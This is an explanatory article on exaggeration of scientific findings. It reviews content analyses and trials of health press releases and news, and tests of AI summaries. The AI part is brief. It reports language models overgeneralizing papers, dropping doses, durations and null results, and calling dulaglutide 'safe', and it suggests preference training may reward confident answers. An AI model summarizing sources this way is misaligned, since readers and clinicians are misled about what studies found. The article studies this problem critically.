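# Do more capable AI assistants exaggerate research findings more? Evidence from science journalism and model testing

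## What it means to exaggerate a finding, and the claim to be tested

Exaggerating a scientific finding means stating it more strongly, broadly or certainly than its source does. Researchers have studied exaggeration mainly in university press releases and health news, by comparing each retelling with the original journal article. AI assistants now retell findings too. These are language models that developers train to answer users' requests and sell in chat products such as ChatGPT or through programming interfaces. Many people ask them to summarize papers they would otherwise have had to read.

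*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested ten models and reported that most of the newer ones broadened papers' conclusions more than older ones did. Readers could take this result as support for the larger claim that AI exaggerates more as it becomes more capable.

One of their examples concerns dulaglutide, a weekly injection for type 2 diabetes. The review *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists for the Treatment of Type 2 Diabetes* outlines the trial: 154 participants aged 10 to 17 received one of two doses or a placebo for 26 weeks. The investigators concluded that, at 0.75 or 1.5 mg, the drug "was superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control" (keeping blood sugar in range) over that period in youths with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they also took metformin or basal insulin. They added that the drug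 had no effect on body mass index. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B turned this into the statement that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in youths with the disease.

### The forms of exaggeration

A retelling can strengthen a finding's causal claim. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) graded the main statements of articles, press releases and news stories on a seven-point scale. *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (Wright and Augenstein, 2021) mapped those grades onto a four-level scale that Li and colleagues defined in 2017.

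| Level | Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | There is no relationship | Wine has no relation to cancer risk |
| 1 | Correlation, including ambiguous wording | Wine is "associated with" or "linked to" cancer |
| 2 | Conditional cause | Wine "might" or "can" increase cancer risk |
| 3 | Direct cause | Wine increases cancer risk |

If the source stands at level *s* and the retelling at level *r*, the retelling exaggerates when *r* > *s*, matches when *r* = *s* and downplays when *r* < *s*. Level 0 is an explicit denial, and a text that doesn't mention the relationship gets no level. Unlike the seven-point version, this shorter scale does not distinguish "might" from "can". Both dulaglutide statements are at level 3, because the trial was a randomized comparison and its investigators already credited the drug with the improvement, so a study that measured only the strength of causal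 claims would not classify the model's sentence as an exaggeration.

The exaggeration at issue is overgeneralization, which means extending a result from the people or conditions studied to a larger class. It usually takes the form of a generic, a statement about a whole category with no quantity given. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) give the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events" in *Generics in science communication*. Generics don't specify how many members of the category they cover. As Peters and Chin-Yee point out, "children like sweets" could refer to some children, most or all. Peters and Chin-Yee also count a change from past to present tense as overgeneralization. "Was superior" reports what happened in one sample, while "is effective" extends the result to patients now.

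A writer can also exaggerate how certain a finding is, by deleting a hedge (a word such as "may" or "suggests" that marks uncertainty) or by adding a word such as "proven". But a report can sound less certain than the paper while exaggerating in other ways. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. A paper had reported with confidence that fathers' conversations about weight were correlated with dieting or unhealthy weight control among adolescents. The popular version said that parents who talk to kids about their weight "could" cause eating disorders. It extended the finding from fathers to parents and turned a correlation into a cause, even though its wording was less certain. A hedge in a summary is therefore poor evidence that the summary is restrained.

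Advice goes beyond what happened to say what somebody should do. Sumner and colleagues distinguished implicit advice, explicit advice to people other than the reader (such as doctors) and explicit advice to the reader. They counted a press release as exaggerated when its advice was more direct than the journal article's. A trial result alone is not enough to settle what to recommend, because that also depends on harms, costs and the alternatives.

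The last form is inference from animals to humans. For studies of animals, cells or simulations, Sumner and colleagues checked whether the main statement mentioned the non-human subjects, implied human ones or named humans outright. They cite an estimate that less than 10% of non-human research leads to clinical use in people, so presenting a non-human result as a human one can mislead readers more than most changes of wording.

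Spin and sensationalism are closely related to exaggeration. Spin is reporting that makes a treatment look more beneficial than the trial's results show. Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, use the term whether or not the spin was intentional. Sensationalism is wording meant to stir the reader, and it can leave the reported result unchanged. For example, the American Diabetes Association's press release on the dulaglutide trial, *Data Shows Potential Breakthrough Treatment Option for Glucose Management in Adolescents*, has an excited headline, but its text includes both doses, the 26-week period and the lack of an effect on BMI.

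Such fine distinctions are hard to apply consistently. Wührl and colleagues' crowdworkers all had degrees in relevant fields, but they reached a kappa of only about 0.2 on causality and on generality (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Coders who followed detailed protocols agreed much more, with an average kappa of 0.88 for Sumner and colleagues and values between 0.79 and 0.95 for Peters and Chin-Yee.

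### What the dulaglutide sentence lost

| In the investigators' conclusion | In the model's sentence | Form of exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | No dose | Overgeneralization to other doses |
| Superior to placebo | "Effective" | Overgeneralization beyond the comparison made |
| Through 26 weeks | No period | Overgeneralization to longer use |
| "Was" | "Is" | Overgeneralization from a sample to patients now |
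| With or without metformin or basal insulin | No background treatment | Overgeneralization to patients on other drugs |
| No effect on BMI | Nothing | Spin, by omission of a null result |
| No verdict on safety | "Safe" | Greater certainty, and spin |
| No recommendation | "Treatment option" | Implicit advice |

Some of these omissions matter more than others. Dropping the phrase about metformin and insulin loses little, because it covers most of the patients a doctor would see. The BMI result matters more, because drugs of this class are well known for weight loss in adults, and a parent might reasonably expect the same in a child. "Safe" also leaves out that nausea, vomiting and diarrhoea were more frequent with dulaglutide than with placebo, though mostly mild and brief. However, the model did specify the population, youths with type 2 diabetes, and Peters and Chin-Yee quote only one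 sentence of its summary. Other sentences may have given the dose or the duration.

### Faithful reports and warranted claims

A faithful report keeps the strength, scope and certainty of its source, even if the source is wrong. A claim is warranted if the evidence supports it, regardless of what the source says. In computer science, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) makes a similar distinction between faithfulness, which is consistency with the source provided, and factuality, which is agreement with knowledge of the world. *FaithBench* (2024) gives the example of a passage which states that water has a smell. A summary of that passage that calls water odourless would be true but unfaithful.

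The dulaglutide sentence is a realistic case of the same kind, since it is unfaithful to the conclusion it summarizes but mostly warranted. *CDTL Review and Division Summary Memo for Regulatory Action* (Archdeacon, 2022) explains why the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended the drug's approval to patients aged 10 and over. The memo relies on a trial that matches the published one in sponsor, size, doses and length. Relative to placebo, the two doses lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, by 1.19 and 1.51 percentage points. The reviewers found no new safety problem, and the safety profile was comparable to that in adults apart from somewhat more injection-site reactions. "An effective and safe treatment option" is therefore close to the regulator's judgment. It is still too broad in places, because the approval covers two doses, alongside diet and exercise,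 and excludes children under 10.

In the opposite case, a summary is faithful to a source that is itself overstated. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the abstract of a trial that compared two drugs in 400 women with advanced breast cancer. The main outcome was the time until the disease progressed. The hazard ratio, the rate of progression on treatment A divided by the rate on comparator B, was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. That range is compatible with a rate anywhere from 26% lower to 14% higher on treatment A. The trial's authors nevertheless concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective as comparator B". Researchers who later edited the abstract to remove its spin wrote that treatment A "was not more effective". An assistant that repeated the original wording would faithfully report a claim that the main result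 does not support.

Most research on both journalists and AI models measures how faithful a summary is to the paper. Sumner and colleagues used the journal article as their baseline but stressed that they were not assuming it was true. Peters and Chin-Yee likewise did not judge whether the original conclusions were justified. This choice is sensible, because judging what the evidence supports takes an expert in each field, and experts disagree. But Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue in *Generalization bias in science* that scientists themselves generalize their findings automatically and often without sufficient evidence. Where they are right, a summary can score well on faithfulness and still mislead readers by repeating the paper's own overgeneralization.

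The baseline can also shift within an article. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used an OpenAI model to rate how strongly authors stated their main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusions of papers from eight journals. The discussion received the lowest rating in six of the journals. No human checked the ratings, but if they are roughly right, a summary can be faithful to an abstract and still state the result more strongly than the discussion does.

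Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) come closer to measuring whether a conclusion is warranted in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They compare each conclusion in an AI-written report with all the evidence in the documents the report cites, including evidence that qualifies or contradicts it. A conclusion can therefore fail even if one of its citations supports it. The measure still assumes that the cited documents are accurate.

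### How developers make an assistant

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text. They adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it better predicts each next word or fragment of a word. The text includes journal articles, press releases, news stories and advertisements, and the model picks up the phrasing of all of them, including any overstatement.

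A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. In instruction tuning, developers train it further on requests paired with good answers written by people or other models. The model learns from these examples what a summary looks like. If the example summaries tend to drop doses and durations, the model will probably learn to drop them too.

Preference training then adjusts the model towards the answers that raters prefer. The raters, who may be people or other AI models, choose between two or more answers to the same request. Developers commonly use these choices to train a reward model, which scores new answers, and then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. A rater who compares two summaries of the dulaglutide trial without opening the paper can tell which one reads better, but cannot tell that one left out the BMI result. Peters and Chin-Yee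 suspect that raters favour confident, widely applicable answers, though they did not test this.

The remaining stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts problems whose solutions a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or code that must pass tests, and training reinforces whatever led to the successful attempts. This stage has contributed much to recent gains in reasoning and programming. No equally simple program can check whether a summary keeps to the scope of a paper, so those gains might improve summaries, have no effect on them, or come with new habits that make them worse.

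In practice, developers mix and repeat these stages and publish few details, so when two products behave differently, outsiders usually cannot tell which stage caused the difference.

### Three versions of the claim

The suspicion that better AI exaggerates more can mean at least three things, and they need very different evidence.

(a) **Newer products exaggerate more.** This claim is about the products companies have sold so far. To support it, researchers would give successive models from several developers the same papers, prompts and settings, and have coders score the summaries without knowing which model wrote them. Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison provides roughly this kind of evidence for models on sale up to March 2025. The next release can reverse such a trend, so the evidence soon goes out of date.

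(b) **Greater capability itself causes more exaggeration.** Capability here means performance on broad benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and task completion. The best evidence would come from an experiment in which a developer built models of differing capability, gave them all the same instruction tuning and preference training, and found that exaggeration rose with capability. A correlation across commercial products cannot show that capability is the cause, because developers also change the training data, the raters' guidelines and the default length of answers when they improve a model. Anyone who reports that newer models overgeneralize more and concludes that capability is the cause has moved from level 1 of the causal scale to level 3.

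(c) **Capability cannot rise without a loss of faithfulness.** Examples alone cannot prove this claim. Proving it would take an argument that whatever makes a model more capable must also make it less faithful. One model that clearly beats its predecessor on broad benchmarks, and does at least as well on the same sound test of faithfulness, would refute it. There is also reason to doubt the claim before any testing, because noticing that a result holds for two doses and 26 weeks is a skill that ought to improve with capability, though a model that notices the qualifier may still leave it out of its answer.

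If (c) were true, (b) would follow, and newer products would exaggerate more to the extent that they were more capable and nothing else offset the effect. The reverse inferences do not hold, because a rise in exaggeration among new products might come entirely from a change in what raters rewarded.

Release date, model size and capability are not interchangeable measures. Size is the number of parameters, which many companies do not disclose. The versions of LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.3 that Peters and Chin-Yee tested both have 70 billion parameters, yet the newer model overgeneralized far more, so size cannot explain the difference. Size is also an unreliable measure of capability, because better data and training often let a small new model outperform a large old one. Comparing models by release date combines the effects of everything the developer changed between them. Even among systems tested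 side by side in 2026, Singha Roy and colleagues rated 1 to 3% of the conclusions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as severely overstated, depending on the set of questions, compared with 22 to 35% of those from Google's Gemini Deep Research.

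## Content analyses: where exaggeration enters health news

Most health findings reach the public after researchers publish a journal article, their university or the journal issues a press release, and journalists write news stories, often relying heavily on the release. Suppose a study finds a correlation between stress and drinking wine, and a newspaper reports that wine causes stress. The journalist may have introduced the causal claim or copied it from the release. In a content analysis, trained coders compare the same claim in the article, the release and the news story, which can show where the causal claim first appeared.

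To check causal claims, the coders in Sumner and colleagues' 2014 study took the strongest statement in the article's abstract and discussion. They used the seven-point scale to compare it with the title and first two sentences of the release and of each news story, where writers usually put the main claim. For advice, they searched the full text of all three documents. For non-human research, they compared the main statements of the release and the story with any statements about humans in the article's abstract and discussion.

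Under these rules, a causal headline does not count as exaggerated if a long discussion contains even one causal sentence, so the count of exaggerations is conservative.

### Press releases from 20 universities

Sumner and colleagues collected the 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011 about published health-related studies, along with the journal articles and 668 news stories about them.

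| Form of exaggeration | Releases that had it | News stories that had it when the release did | News stories that had it when the release did not | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% of 213 | 58% | 17% | 6.5 (3.5 to 12) |
| Stronger causal claim from correlational research | 33% of 182 | 81% | 18% | 20 (7.6 to 51) |
| Inference to humans from non-human research | 36% of 105 | 86% | 10% | 56 (15 to 211) |

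The 40% refers to the 213 releases for which the article, the release or a news story gave some advice. The 85 releases with exaggerated advice are only 18% of the full sample. The second row covers only observational studies, and the third only non-human research. The paper's abstract gives the percentages without these denominators, and later accounts introduced other errors. For example, a page of expert reactions from the New Zealand Science Media Centre, *Bad media releases to blame for media's exaggerated reporting of health findings* (2014), says the comparison was with journals' press releases instead of journal articles, and its headline presents an association as a cause.

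The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and an odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. For causal claims, the odds of an exaggerated story were 0.81 ÷ 0.19 = 4.26 when the release was exaggerated and 0.18 ÷ 0.82 = 0.22 when it was not. Dividing the first by the second gives about 19.4, which differs from the published 19.7 because of rounding. Exaggeration was 4.5 times as common after an exaggerated release (81% against 18%), not 20 times, because odds ratios are much larger than ratios of percentages when the event is frequent. The figure of 56 for human inference is very imprecise, because only 48 of those releases led to any news.

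Applying the percentages to the number of stories in each group suggests that about 70% of the stories with exaggerated causal claims, and about three quarters of those with exaggerated advice, followed a release that already contained the exaggeration. Journalists also added some themselves, since 10 to 18% of stories went beyond the journal article when the release had not.

These figures do not prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. A press officer and a journalist might both overstate a striking journal article in the same way, even if the journalist never read the release. Sumner and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but point to other evidence that releases are journalists' main source, including the quotations and study details that appeared in the stories.

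Scientists and press officers usually draft a university's press release together, and the university does not send it out without the scientists' approval. The figures therefore do not show that press officers are to blame for the exaggeration, and Sumner and colleagues assign most of the responsibility to the scientific authors. In their preliminary survey, a surprising number of scientists were willing to say that their own releases went beyond what the science justified.

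### Journals' press releases, and what happens to caveats

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, applied the same method to 534 press releases issued in 2011 by eight journals, including *The Lancet*, *The BMJ*, *Science* and *Nature*. These releases exaggerated less often than the universities' had, with 23% giving more direct advice than the article and 21% making a stronger causal claim. Many scientists would expect the opposite, because they assume that authors restrain press officers, and authors usually have less say over a journal's release than over a university's. The researchers suggest that journals may feel less pressure to compete for attention.

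Exaggeration in journals' press releases was still associated with exaggeration in the news. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 80% of the stories did too, compared with 26% when it did not.

The same paper examined caveats, which are statements that limit a claim. One example is a note that more research is needed to tell whether vitamin D prevents bowel cancer or whether people with higher levels are healthier in general. Caveats are rare, so the researchers combined the journal and university samples, for a total of 996 releases. Only 14% of the releases on correlational research included a caveat about the causal statement. When the release had one, 46% of the news stories did as well, compared with 10% when it did not. (The results section gives an odds ratio of 7.6 for this comparison and the abstract gives 9.5. The percentages agree with 7.6.)

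Journalists therefore pass on caution, but less reliably than they pass on exaggeration. Coders searched each whole story for the caveat, and more than half of the stories lacked it even when the release included one. Releases with caveats were neither more nor less exaggerated than those without.

### What held in the replication

In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) replicated the original study with press releases from the same 20 universities. They sampled 348 releases from the first halves of 2014 and 2015, and two researchers independently coded every set of documents. Sumner co-wrote both papers, so the replication was not by an outside group.

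| | Universities, 2011 | Journals, 2011 | Universities, 2014 and 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases with exaggerated advice | 40% | 23% | 51% |
| Odds ratio for advice in news | 6.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Releases with exaggerated causal claims | 33% | 21% | 27% |
| Odds ratio for causal claims in news | 20 | 10.9 | 23.7 |
| Releases with exaggerated human inference | 36% | 11% | 21% |
| Odds ratio for human inference in news | 56 | Too few cases | 26.5 |

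Stories exaggerated causal claims in 82% of cases when the release did and in 16% when it did not, almost the same as in the original. The association also held for human inference, where the figures were 72% and 9%.

Bratton and colleagues found no such association for advice. News stories exaggerated advice in 49% of cases when the release did and in 60% when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They suspect that the definition of exaggerated advice is at fault. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a press officer may sensibly add a warning not to eat too much of it. The coders would count that warning as exaggeration if the journal article did not include it, though the category was meant for advice to eat more chocolate. The advice analysis was also small, with 70 releases, and used three levels of advice where the original study used four. For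 these reasons, neither the original odds ratio of 6.5 nor the replication's 0.7 deserves much weight.

An independent study by Schat and colleagues supports the causal result. Bratton and colleagues report that it found a strong association between exaggeration in 129 Dutch university press releases and exaggeration in the resulting news. Researchers also rechecked the causal result without counting moves between "associated with", "linked to" and "might cause" as exaggeration, since readers do not consistently distinguish these phrases. The rates of exaggeration fell, but the association remained.

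Content analyses can establish little about why press releases exaggerate. Researchers and press officers told Bratton and colleagues that one reason for describing mouse studies as if they concerned people was to avoid drawing attention to animal laboratories, although someone reading such a release in 2011 could easily have assumed the motive was publicity. Many of the universities signed a 2014 agreement on openness, which committed them to mention animal research in media releases. The share of releases making this kind of human inference fell from 36% to 21%. Bratton and colleagues think the agreement probably explains the decline, but they did not test this.

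Other changes may not be intended to exaggerate. A press officer who replaces "might increase" with "boosts" may only want a shorter sentence. If the aim was publicity, it is unclear whether exaggeration helped, since none of these three studies found convincing evidence that it led to more coverage.

In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) reported that causal overstatement in press releases became less common after researchers studied health news. That research may have influenced press offices, but the timing alone cannot rule out other causes.

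### Newer analyses with a similar design

*Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases* (Eagle and Sherry, 2026) compared 61 academic press releases with the abstracts of the papers they announced. All concerned chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease associated with repeated blows to the head. The researchers scored each causal word from 0 for words such as "associated" to 2 for words such as "causes" or "increases", then averaged the scores in each document. The release had a higher average than the abstract in 39 cases, or 64%.

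That is nearly twice the 33% in the 2011 university sample, but the two numbers measure different things. Any positive gap counted, however small, and the word list ignores context. "No effect" contains a word worth 2 points, for instance. The largest gap in the study came from a release with only one scored word. The study is better evidence that these releases used stronger vocabulary on average than that 64% of them exaggerated a finding.

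Papers are also more restrained than press releases and news in at least one field outside medicine. *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere* (2025) compared the three in coverage of the search for extraterrestrial life. Papers had by far the fewest speculations and promises in every category that the researchers coded.

### When the article is not a sound standard

Nearly all these studies judge exaggeration against the journal article or its abstract, even if that is itself overstated. Some authors word their conclusions too cautiously, so a stronger statement in the press release may be warranted. Sumner and colleagues think such caution is less common than overstatement, because the pressure to publish encourages authors to claim as much as they can justify.

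Sumner and colleagues' coding also leaves out some forms of exaggeration. Wührl and colleagues include changes in certainty and generality, such as extending a finding about older people with type 2 diabetes to everyone with diabetes. Sumner and colleagues' coders would have recorded that change only if it also altered the causal claim or the advice. Peters and Chin-Yee measured this kind of overgeneralization in AI summaries, so the rates for press releases and for assistants are not directly comparable.

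Yavchitz and colleagues checked whether each abstract's conclusion matched the trial's results, so they did not rely entirely on the article's wording. During four months in 2009 and 2010, they collected 70 press releases about randomized trials from EurekAlert!, an online service for science press releases. They looked for spin in each abstract's conclusions, the press release and any news coverage.

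The most common form of spin was failing to acknowledge that the main outcome was not statistically significant. Another was emphasizing that patients improved during treatment, when the trial was meant to compare them with a control group.

Of the 70 abstracts, 28 (40%) had spin in their conclusions. The press releases had spin for 26 of those 28 (93%), compared with 7 of the other 42 (17%). Spin in the abstract was the only factor that still predicted spin in the release after the researchers accounted for journal type and trial size. Releases written by press officers had spin about as often as those written by others (48% and 47%).

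The researchers found news coverage for 41 of the trials. Of these, 17 had spin in the abstract, and for 16 of those the same spin appeared in both the press release and the news. Spin appeared in 21 news items, and Sumner and colleagues count only four whose abstracts had none. For randomized trials, then, most of the spin in the news was already in the published abstract, one step earlier than the 2011 study could detect.

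The spin also appeared to affect readers. Pairs of assessors who read the full articles judged 54% of the treatments beneficial, while others who saw only the press releases judged 79% beneficial. Those who saw only the releases overestimated the benefit for 48% of releases with spin and 8% of those without it. However, spin was harder to code consistently than causal wording (average kappa 0.56), and the sample of 41 news items was small.

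Haneef, Lazarus and colleagues (2015) reported a higher figure in *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention Highlighted in Google Health News*. They found at least one form of spin in 88% of 130 news items about treatments and other interventions, and overgeneralization or misleading extrapolation in 41%. They did not trace the spin back to the research articles, so it is unclear where it began.

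### The studies that people share most

In *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles shared*, Haber, Smith and colleagues (2018) went further by assessing how strong a causal claim each study could support. They identified the 50 studies of health effects whose news coverage people shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2015, and 64 media articles about them. Two reviewers with graduate training in quantitative methods assessed each study independently, and a third made the final judgment. Their criteria included whether the study had dealt with confounders, which are outside factors that could produce the same correlation, and whether its participants resembled the people the result was supposed to apply to.

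The reviewers rated the evidence for a causal effect as low or very low in 70% of the studies and as high or very high in only 6%. They judged the causal language too strong for the evidence in 34% of the studies and 48% of the media articles. When the team instead compared its separate ratings of language and evidence, these shares rose to 42% and 67%.

Haber and colleagues found that media articles used stronger causal language than the study they covered in 55% of cases, matched it in 39% and used weaker language in 6%. They did not examine press releases, so a media article that went beyond the study may have been repeating a release. This result and the finding that most exaggeration arises before the news coverage could therefore both be true.

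The sample is also biased toward popular articles. People may share an article because it makes a dramatic claim, so the most popular articles may be more exaggerated than health news in general. Haber and colleagues anticipated that readers would overlook this, so they included a table of conclusions that their study does not support, such as the conclusion that media organizations systematically overstate findings.

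### Overstatement in the papers themselves

Larger samples of papers show how often authors themselves use causal language. In *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies*, Wang and Yu (2025) trained a language model to classify sentences and applied it to the conclusions of 81,132 abstracts of observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without assigning anyone to a treatment. The model found at least one causal claim in 31.0% of the conclusions. It classified "can" as causal but "may" and "might" as correlational, so the figure excludes weaker causal suggestions.

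Wang and Yu excluded papers whose conclusions made neither a causal nor a correlational claim. With those included, the share would be about 24% of 104,508 papers.

Neither number is a rate of exaggeration, because Wang and Yu did not assess whether each causal claim was warranted, and some methodologists argue that rigorous analysis of observational data can justify causal conclusions. They did find signs that the evidence influences the wording. Cross-sectional studies, which collect all their data at one point in time and offer little basis for causal claims, were among the least likely to contain them.

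But the wording also varied with things that have no obvious bearing on the evidence. Causal claims were more common among smaller teams and less experienced authors. The odds of a causal claim were about 1.8 times as high for papers from Italy as for papers from the United States, after adjustment for the journal, the study design and hundreds of research topics. Unmeasured differences in study quality could explain part of this, but probably not all of it.

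The position paper *The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism* (2024) cites a smaller review in which human readers found inappropriate causal language in the titles or abstracts of 31% of observational studies in four obesity and nutrition journals. The figure matches Wang and Yu's by coincidence, since the reviewers counted only causal language they considered inappropriate.

Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies*, examined papers that *The BMJ* published in 2018. According to *Watch your language*, a 2022 study of veterinary research, 48% of the 60 papers used causal language throughout and another 20% used it inconsistently. Inconsistent papers make it hard to judge whether a retelling exaggerates, because a press officer can find support in them for both a cautious and a strong version of the claim.

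Authors also generalize more broadly than their samples allow. In *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024) read 533 articles from *The Lancet*, *The New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. In 52.5% of the articles, the authors extended a result beyond the national populations they had studied, and 46% contained generics. Broader conclusions were not associated with larger or more international samples.

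Leaving out the country is sometimes harmless, because many treatments work similarly everywhere, but only about 10% of the articles with generalized claims offered any support for applying the result across nationalities. The researchers give examples where the omission matters, such as the blood thinner clopidogrel, which was less effective in Pacific Islanders.

The team also examined 143 summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication that summarizes new research for doctors. Generalized claims appeared in 55% of the summaries and 53% of the articles, so the human summarizers do not seem to have broadened the conclusions much. However, because a summary is far shorter than an article, the generalized claims make up more of what its reader sees.

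Peters, Krauss and Braganza propose one explanation, based on research in cognitive science, which is that people generalize automatically and often without intending to. The medical articles fit this explanation to some extent. Of the 335 whose authors acknowledged limits on generalizing their results, 52% still contained a generalized claim. But authors might also generalize deliberately to make their work sound important, and counting published sentences cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

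Generics appeared in 77% of the *Lancet* articles but only 12% of those in *JAMA*. *JAMA* tells its authors to avoid overgeneralization, whereas *The Lancet* asks for a "general interpretation" of the results. The journals differ in other ways, so the instructions may not explain the gap. Still, the low rate at *JAMA* shows that authors can publish important medical findings without stating them as generics.

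## Trials and experiments: what readability, appeal and causal wording do

Content analyses show where exaggeration enters health news, but not why writers exaggerate. The three usual explanations are that stronger claims attract a larger audience, that everyday causal phrases overstate correlations without the writer noticing, and that writers lose qualifications when they rewrite technical prose for lay readers. A proper test of these explanations changes the wording of a report while keeping the underlying study the same. Most of the experiments measure how editors or readers respond to the wording, and few observe what writers do.

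### Does exaggeration win coverage?

Sumner and colleagues expected exaggerated press releases to attract more news coverage. They tested this in their 2011 sample of university releases, counting a release as covered if it led to at least one news story.

| Form of exaggeration | Covered when the release was not exaggerated | Covered when it was | 95% confidence interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
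| More direct advice | 52% | 59% | −6 to 21 points |
| Stronger causal claim | 50% | 57% | −9 to 22 points |
| Inference to humans | 43% | 50% | −13 to 27 points |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but all three favour exaggeration by about 7 points. The intervals include a 20-point advantage, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Among releases that got coverage, those with exaggerated causal claims averaged 2.7 stories and the others 2.8. Universities that exaggerated more often did not get noticeably more coverage either. In their replication, Bratton and colleagues also found no detectable difference for causal claims.

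Sumner and colleagues caution that the exaggerated releases in this comparison may have described less newsworthy studies, which would have received even less coverage if the press office had described them accurately. They also found that releases with a caveat about causation got coverage more often than those without (69% against 51%), but press officers may have included caveats only when they already expected strong interest. Schat and colleagues found a small difference in the opposite direction in their Dutch sample.

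### The randomized trial of press releases

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, addressed this problem with a randomized trial. Nine UK press offices at journals, universities and funders sent them 312 health-related press releases just before issuing them. The researchers randomly assigned each one to a group:

- **Claim alignment (64 releases).** They suggested changes so that the headline and main claims matched the type of evidence. Experiments could have direct claims such as "increases", while observational studies had to use cautious wording such as "may increase" or "is associated with".
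- **Causality statement (79 releases).** They suggested a sentence about whether the study could show cause and effect. For an observational study this was a caveat.
- **Both changes (80 releases).**
- **Control (89 releases).** They suggested an irrelevant synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage".

The press offices could accept, edit or reject each suggestion. Two coders who did not know which group each release was in then examined the 2,257 news stories that followed. The researchers analysed the results first by each release's assigned group, and then by the wording the press office issued.

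| Outcome | By assigned group: change suggested or not | By issued wording: feature present or not |
|---|---|---|
| News headline matched the evidence | 56% and 52% | 60% and 32% |
| Main claim in the news matched the evidence | 62% and 60% | 67% and 39% |
| News included a causality statement | 15% and 10% | 20% and under 1% |
| Release with aligned claims got coverage | 55% and 55% | 58% and 60%, or the reverse |
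| Release with a causality statement got coverage | 53% and 56% | 66% and 52% |

(The paper's abstract and results section give the 58% and 60% in opposite orders. The difference is not significant in either case.)

Only the comparison by assigned group keeps the benefit of randomization, and its only significant result is the 4-point improvement in headlines. That improvement came almost entirely from the releases assigned both changes. Headlines matched the evidence in 62% of stories based on those releases, compared with 49 to 52% in the other three groups. The trial was too small to test combinations of changes reliably.

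The groups differed little because their press releases ended up similar. Many drafts were already cautious when they arrived, and the offices accepted only 41% of the suggested headline changes and about 60% of the other suggestions. The main claims matched the evidence in 91% of the releases assigned to alignment and 82% of the rest.

This also weakens the finding that caution did not reduce coverage. Suppose that aligning a claim lowered a release's chance of coverage by 20 percentage points. The share of releases with aligned claims differed by only 9 points between the groups, so average coverage would differ by less than 2 points, which a trial of this size could not detect. The identical 55% figures are therefore compatible with a substantial reduction in coverage from aligning claims.

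Comparing releases by the wording they were issued with is more sensitive, but it shows only a correlation. Press offices may have been more willing to add a caveat to a release about a large, prominent study, which could explain why releases with causality statements got more coverage. The finding on news content is more convincing, because journalists read these releases and almost no story explained whether the study could show causation unless the release did. Even when the release included that explanation, 80% of the stories left it out.

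The trial also showed that press officers can write cautiously without much persuasion. Over 30% of their draft releases about observational studies included explicit caveats about causation before the researchers had suggested any changes, up from under 10% of such releases in 2014 and 2015. Offices that volunteered for the trial may already have been changing their practice, so this increase may not be typical.

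### How editors and readers respond to caveats

Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, had full control over the wording. In one experiment, 29 postgraduate journalism students worked in a mock newsroom and decided which press releases deserved a news article. For 16 of the releases, some students saw a version with a caveat and others saw the same release without one. The researchers also varied whether the headline used causal or cautious language.

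Neither change affected the students' decisions. For the releases with caveats, they gave 17 reasons that related to the caveat and 306 that did not, such as audience size, novelty and the topic's general appeal. This study is a better test of newsworthiness than the press release trial because every participant saw the intended wording. But journalism students may judge differently from experienced editors, and these students did not have to sell the stories they chose.

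In the other experiments, members of the public read short news stories with and without caveats. A sentence calling for more research lowered their rating of the researchers' confidence by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. When the caveat also explained a specific limitation, the rating fell by about 19 points. Ratings of interest and ease of understanding did not change.

Bott and colleagues also tested caveats that made no sense. One was introduced as a limitation but then mentioned activity in an unrelated brain area. It still lowered perceived confidence by about 6 points, so readers seem to respond partly to being told there is a limitation, whether or not they understand it. Introducing the same obscure material as "an exciting development" did not make readers find the story more interesting.

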